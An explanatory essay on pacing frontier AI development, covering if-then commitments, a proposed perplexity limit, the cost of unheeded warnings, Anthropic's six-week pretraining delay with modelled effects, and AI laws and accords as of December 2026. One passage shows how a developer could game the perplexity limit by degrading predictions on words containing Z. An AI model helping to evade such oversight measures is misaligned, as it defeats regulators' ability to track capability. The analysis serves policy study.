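A rule can also be written to take effect only when certain evidence appears. Holden Karnofsky described such "if-then" commitments in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. A company might promise, for example, that if its AI can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the company will make sure users can't easily get that help. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company delays the model. The promise places little burden on the company if the capability never appears, so people who disagree about how likely it is can still agree on the promise.

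Three parts have to fit together:

- a threshold, the level of capability or danger at which the commitment applies;
- a measurement that shows, early enough, whether an AI system is near that level;
- a response that someone has prepared, has the authority to carry out and can complete in time.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a version in November 2026. Developers would agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and not cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone. If $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next at position $i$, then

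$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}, \qquad L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

where $N$ is the number of words. $L$ is called the loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, and better models score lower.

The threshold can be wrong because nobody knows which level of perplexity corresponds to which danger. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki himself listed the gap between perplexity and practical tests of capability among the proposal's problems. He also noted that nobody knows how low perplexity can go.

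A limit on pretraining loss can miss a real advance. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then improve it through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks such as writing code. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on this second stage. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still make its AI much more capable.

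Companies could also cheat. Larsen and colleagues observe that a model could surely be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Suppose one word in a hundred contains a Z, and a developer makes the model treat every such word as $e^{50}$ times less likely than before. The loss rises by 50/100 = 0.5, and perplexity goes up by 65%. The model scores far worse, but it can still do almost everything it could before. An auditor would easily catch this trick, but probably not every subtler one.

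Honest measurements can fail too, as when NASA's software flagged the low ozone readings over Antarctica as probable errors.

The response is the hardest part to test in advance. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI announced better security for its research environments, wider monitoring of its models' written reasoning and more research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The threshold and the measurement seem to have worked, since the company acted on early signs. But OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, interpreted the evidence and chose the response. The April 2025 version of its framework also lets it relax its requirements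 if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of occasional decisions to slow down. He added that companies should use the extra time to build preventive controls, which still seemed to be missing.

### When nobody uses the option

An option to regulate later only helps if someone decides when to use it. Winter and Bullock want governments to be ready "if it ever becomes clear that regulation is needed", but with a rare, high-impact risk, the need may not become clear until after the harm. Good evidence can also go unused, as when an American committee chairman did not pass on a British report on the atomic bomb.

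The two-period example of a possibly dangerous technology can show how much this matters. Preparing and then waiting cost 5.08 there, compared with 6 for restricting the technology at once, but this assumed that people always act on a warning. If they act with probability $a$, the cost of preparing becomes

$$1 + 0.1 \times \big[\,0.2 \times 100 + 0.8 \times \big(26a + 100(1-a)\big)\big] = 11 - 5.92a$$

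The figure of 26 is the cost of a late restriction plus the loss expected if it fails. Preparing is better than restricting at once only if $a$ is above about 84%. If nobody acts on a warning, preparing costs 11, which is 1 more than doing nothing.

The objection is correct, but preparing is still better than doing nothing if people act on more than about one warning in six. The objection is a stronger argument against choosing preparation over early restriction than against preparing at all. The example also leaves out any effect inspectors have just by being there, such as making companies more careful.

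One way to raise $a$ is to change what happens if officials can't decide. If a law lets a company release a model unless the regulator objects, indecision leads to release. Requiring approval first would delay the release instead. Approval is therefore safer when warnings are hard to interpret, though developers of harmless models must also go through it. A law could limit that burden by requiring approval only above a threshold, with a deadline for the decision and a named official responsible for it.

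Some advocates of early limits want rules that work without anyone having to judge how dangerous a particular model is. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies first disclose how they use their computing power, with an auditor to check, and that the share used to develop more capable systems then be capped. The rest would go to serving customers, safety research and similar work. Someone would still have to choose the cap and decide which research counted towards it.

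### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the trained system. No incident had prompted the decision, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

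The AI Futures Project put the delay into its model of AI progress and found that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of only two to three days later, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The two figures differ so much because research continued during the six weeks. The model tracks a quantity called effective compute,

$$E = C \times S$$

where $C$ is the computing power used for training and $S$ is the efficiency of the software. Researchers improve $S$ by running experiments, and AI increasingly helps them write the code and choose which experiments to run. In most of the model's simulations, software accounts for the majority of progress towards human-level AI, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

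Anthropic delayed one run but kept doing research, so $S$ kept rising. A model that starts training in January can use discoveries from November and December, so it will be better than one that started in November. The main loss is the help the new model would have given to research during the weeks when it would otherwise have been available. If the only effect of delaying a run by 42 days is to slow research by a fraction $f$ for 42 days, then a total research delay of two to three days implies that $f$ is about 5% to 7%. If all research had stopped as well, $f$ would have been 100% and research would have been delayed by about six weeks.

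Other measures last longer or affect research more directly. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve future ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, and Lifland both used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effects of waiting.

| Measure | What it delays | Modelled delay |
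|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run put off by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
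| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | Rapid self-improvement by AI | About a year |

The last figure is a rough estimate by Larsen and Dean. The milestones differ, so the rows are only loosely comparable, but the pattern is clear enough. Delaying one run is a perturbation, whereas a waiting period or a cap is a parameter change whose effects accumulate. A repeated 14-day wait can therefore achieve more than a single delay three times as long. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Anthropic's models separate the start of self-improvement from a much more dangerous level. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, but Gould and Bostock get a total delay of 37 days, because research continues with the slightly worse previous model. Häggström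 regards the 14-day commitment as hopelessly inadequate.

The estimate of two to three days does not account for the main purpose of Anthropic's delay. If the six weeks make the model's weights harder to steal or its behaviour safer, they reduce the risk without moving the date. Six weeks of security work could help a great deal or very little, and the company has published nothing that lets outsiders judge. The estimate also does not account for whether other companies follow Anthropic's example. Amodei believes that responsible practices spread because job candidates and customers reward them, a process he calls a "Race to the Top". Rivals could also use the delay to catch up.

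The model itself is uncertain. Its makers say that only some of its inputs rest on data and that the others are intuitive guesses. It doesn't represent training data shortages separately, and it leaves out AI that speeds up chip design and manufacture. These omissions probably matter less for comparing two policies than for predicting a date, since they affect both sides of the comparison.

Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check what the company gave up. In the LessWrong discussion of the announcement, one commenter asked whether it had finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Audited disclosures of computing power, like those Larsen and Dean propose, would help settle such questions.

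### AI laws and accords in December 2026

Most measures that governments have adopted build capacity. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require leading developers to publish their policies for preventing catastrophic harm. The EU's AI Act goes further and, since August 2026, has let the European Commission inspect general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

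The main federal agreement in the United States, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary. AI companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to Anthropic's practice of giving independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees.

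Congress has passed none of the major bills on advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, compares three proposals as they stood on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. Each would also leave stronger state laws in place.

| Measure | Status | Kind of intervention |
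|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act: published safety policies | State laws | Capacity |
| EU AI Act: inspections, power to restrict market access | In force | Capacity, with a power to restrict |
| White House accord: safety teams and auditors | Voluntary | Capacity |
| FRONTIER Act: regulator and tests, no binding safety standards | Bill | Capacity, with a power to restrict |
| MONITOR Act: approval before an advanced model's release | Bill | Restriction |
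| SAFE AI Act: government evaluators inside companies, liability, possible limits on the growth of capabilities | Discussion draft | Capacity, steering and a power to restrict |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill | Capacity |

A power to block models counts as capacity until someone uses it, when it becomes a restriction. The MONITOR Act would restrict developers from the start because every advanced model would need approval, whether or not anyone had found a danger. Liability is the only clear case of steering in the table. The SAFE AI Act would make developers pay when their models took unintended actions that harmed other people, giving them a reason to choose designs that are easier to control.

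People who disagree about whether to restrict AI now still support the capacity measures. Lifland wants a pause that Amodei rejects, but backs Amodei's proposals for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. Winter and Bullock, who oppose strict rules now, argue that people who want such rules should support information-gathering measures too.

Even when people agree on the measures, they may not agree on when to start them. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, or in mid-2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. Lifland and his fellow forecasters expect AI to have taken over AI research by then. The White House accord's deadlines come much sooner, but the companies aren't legally required to meet them.
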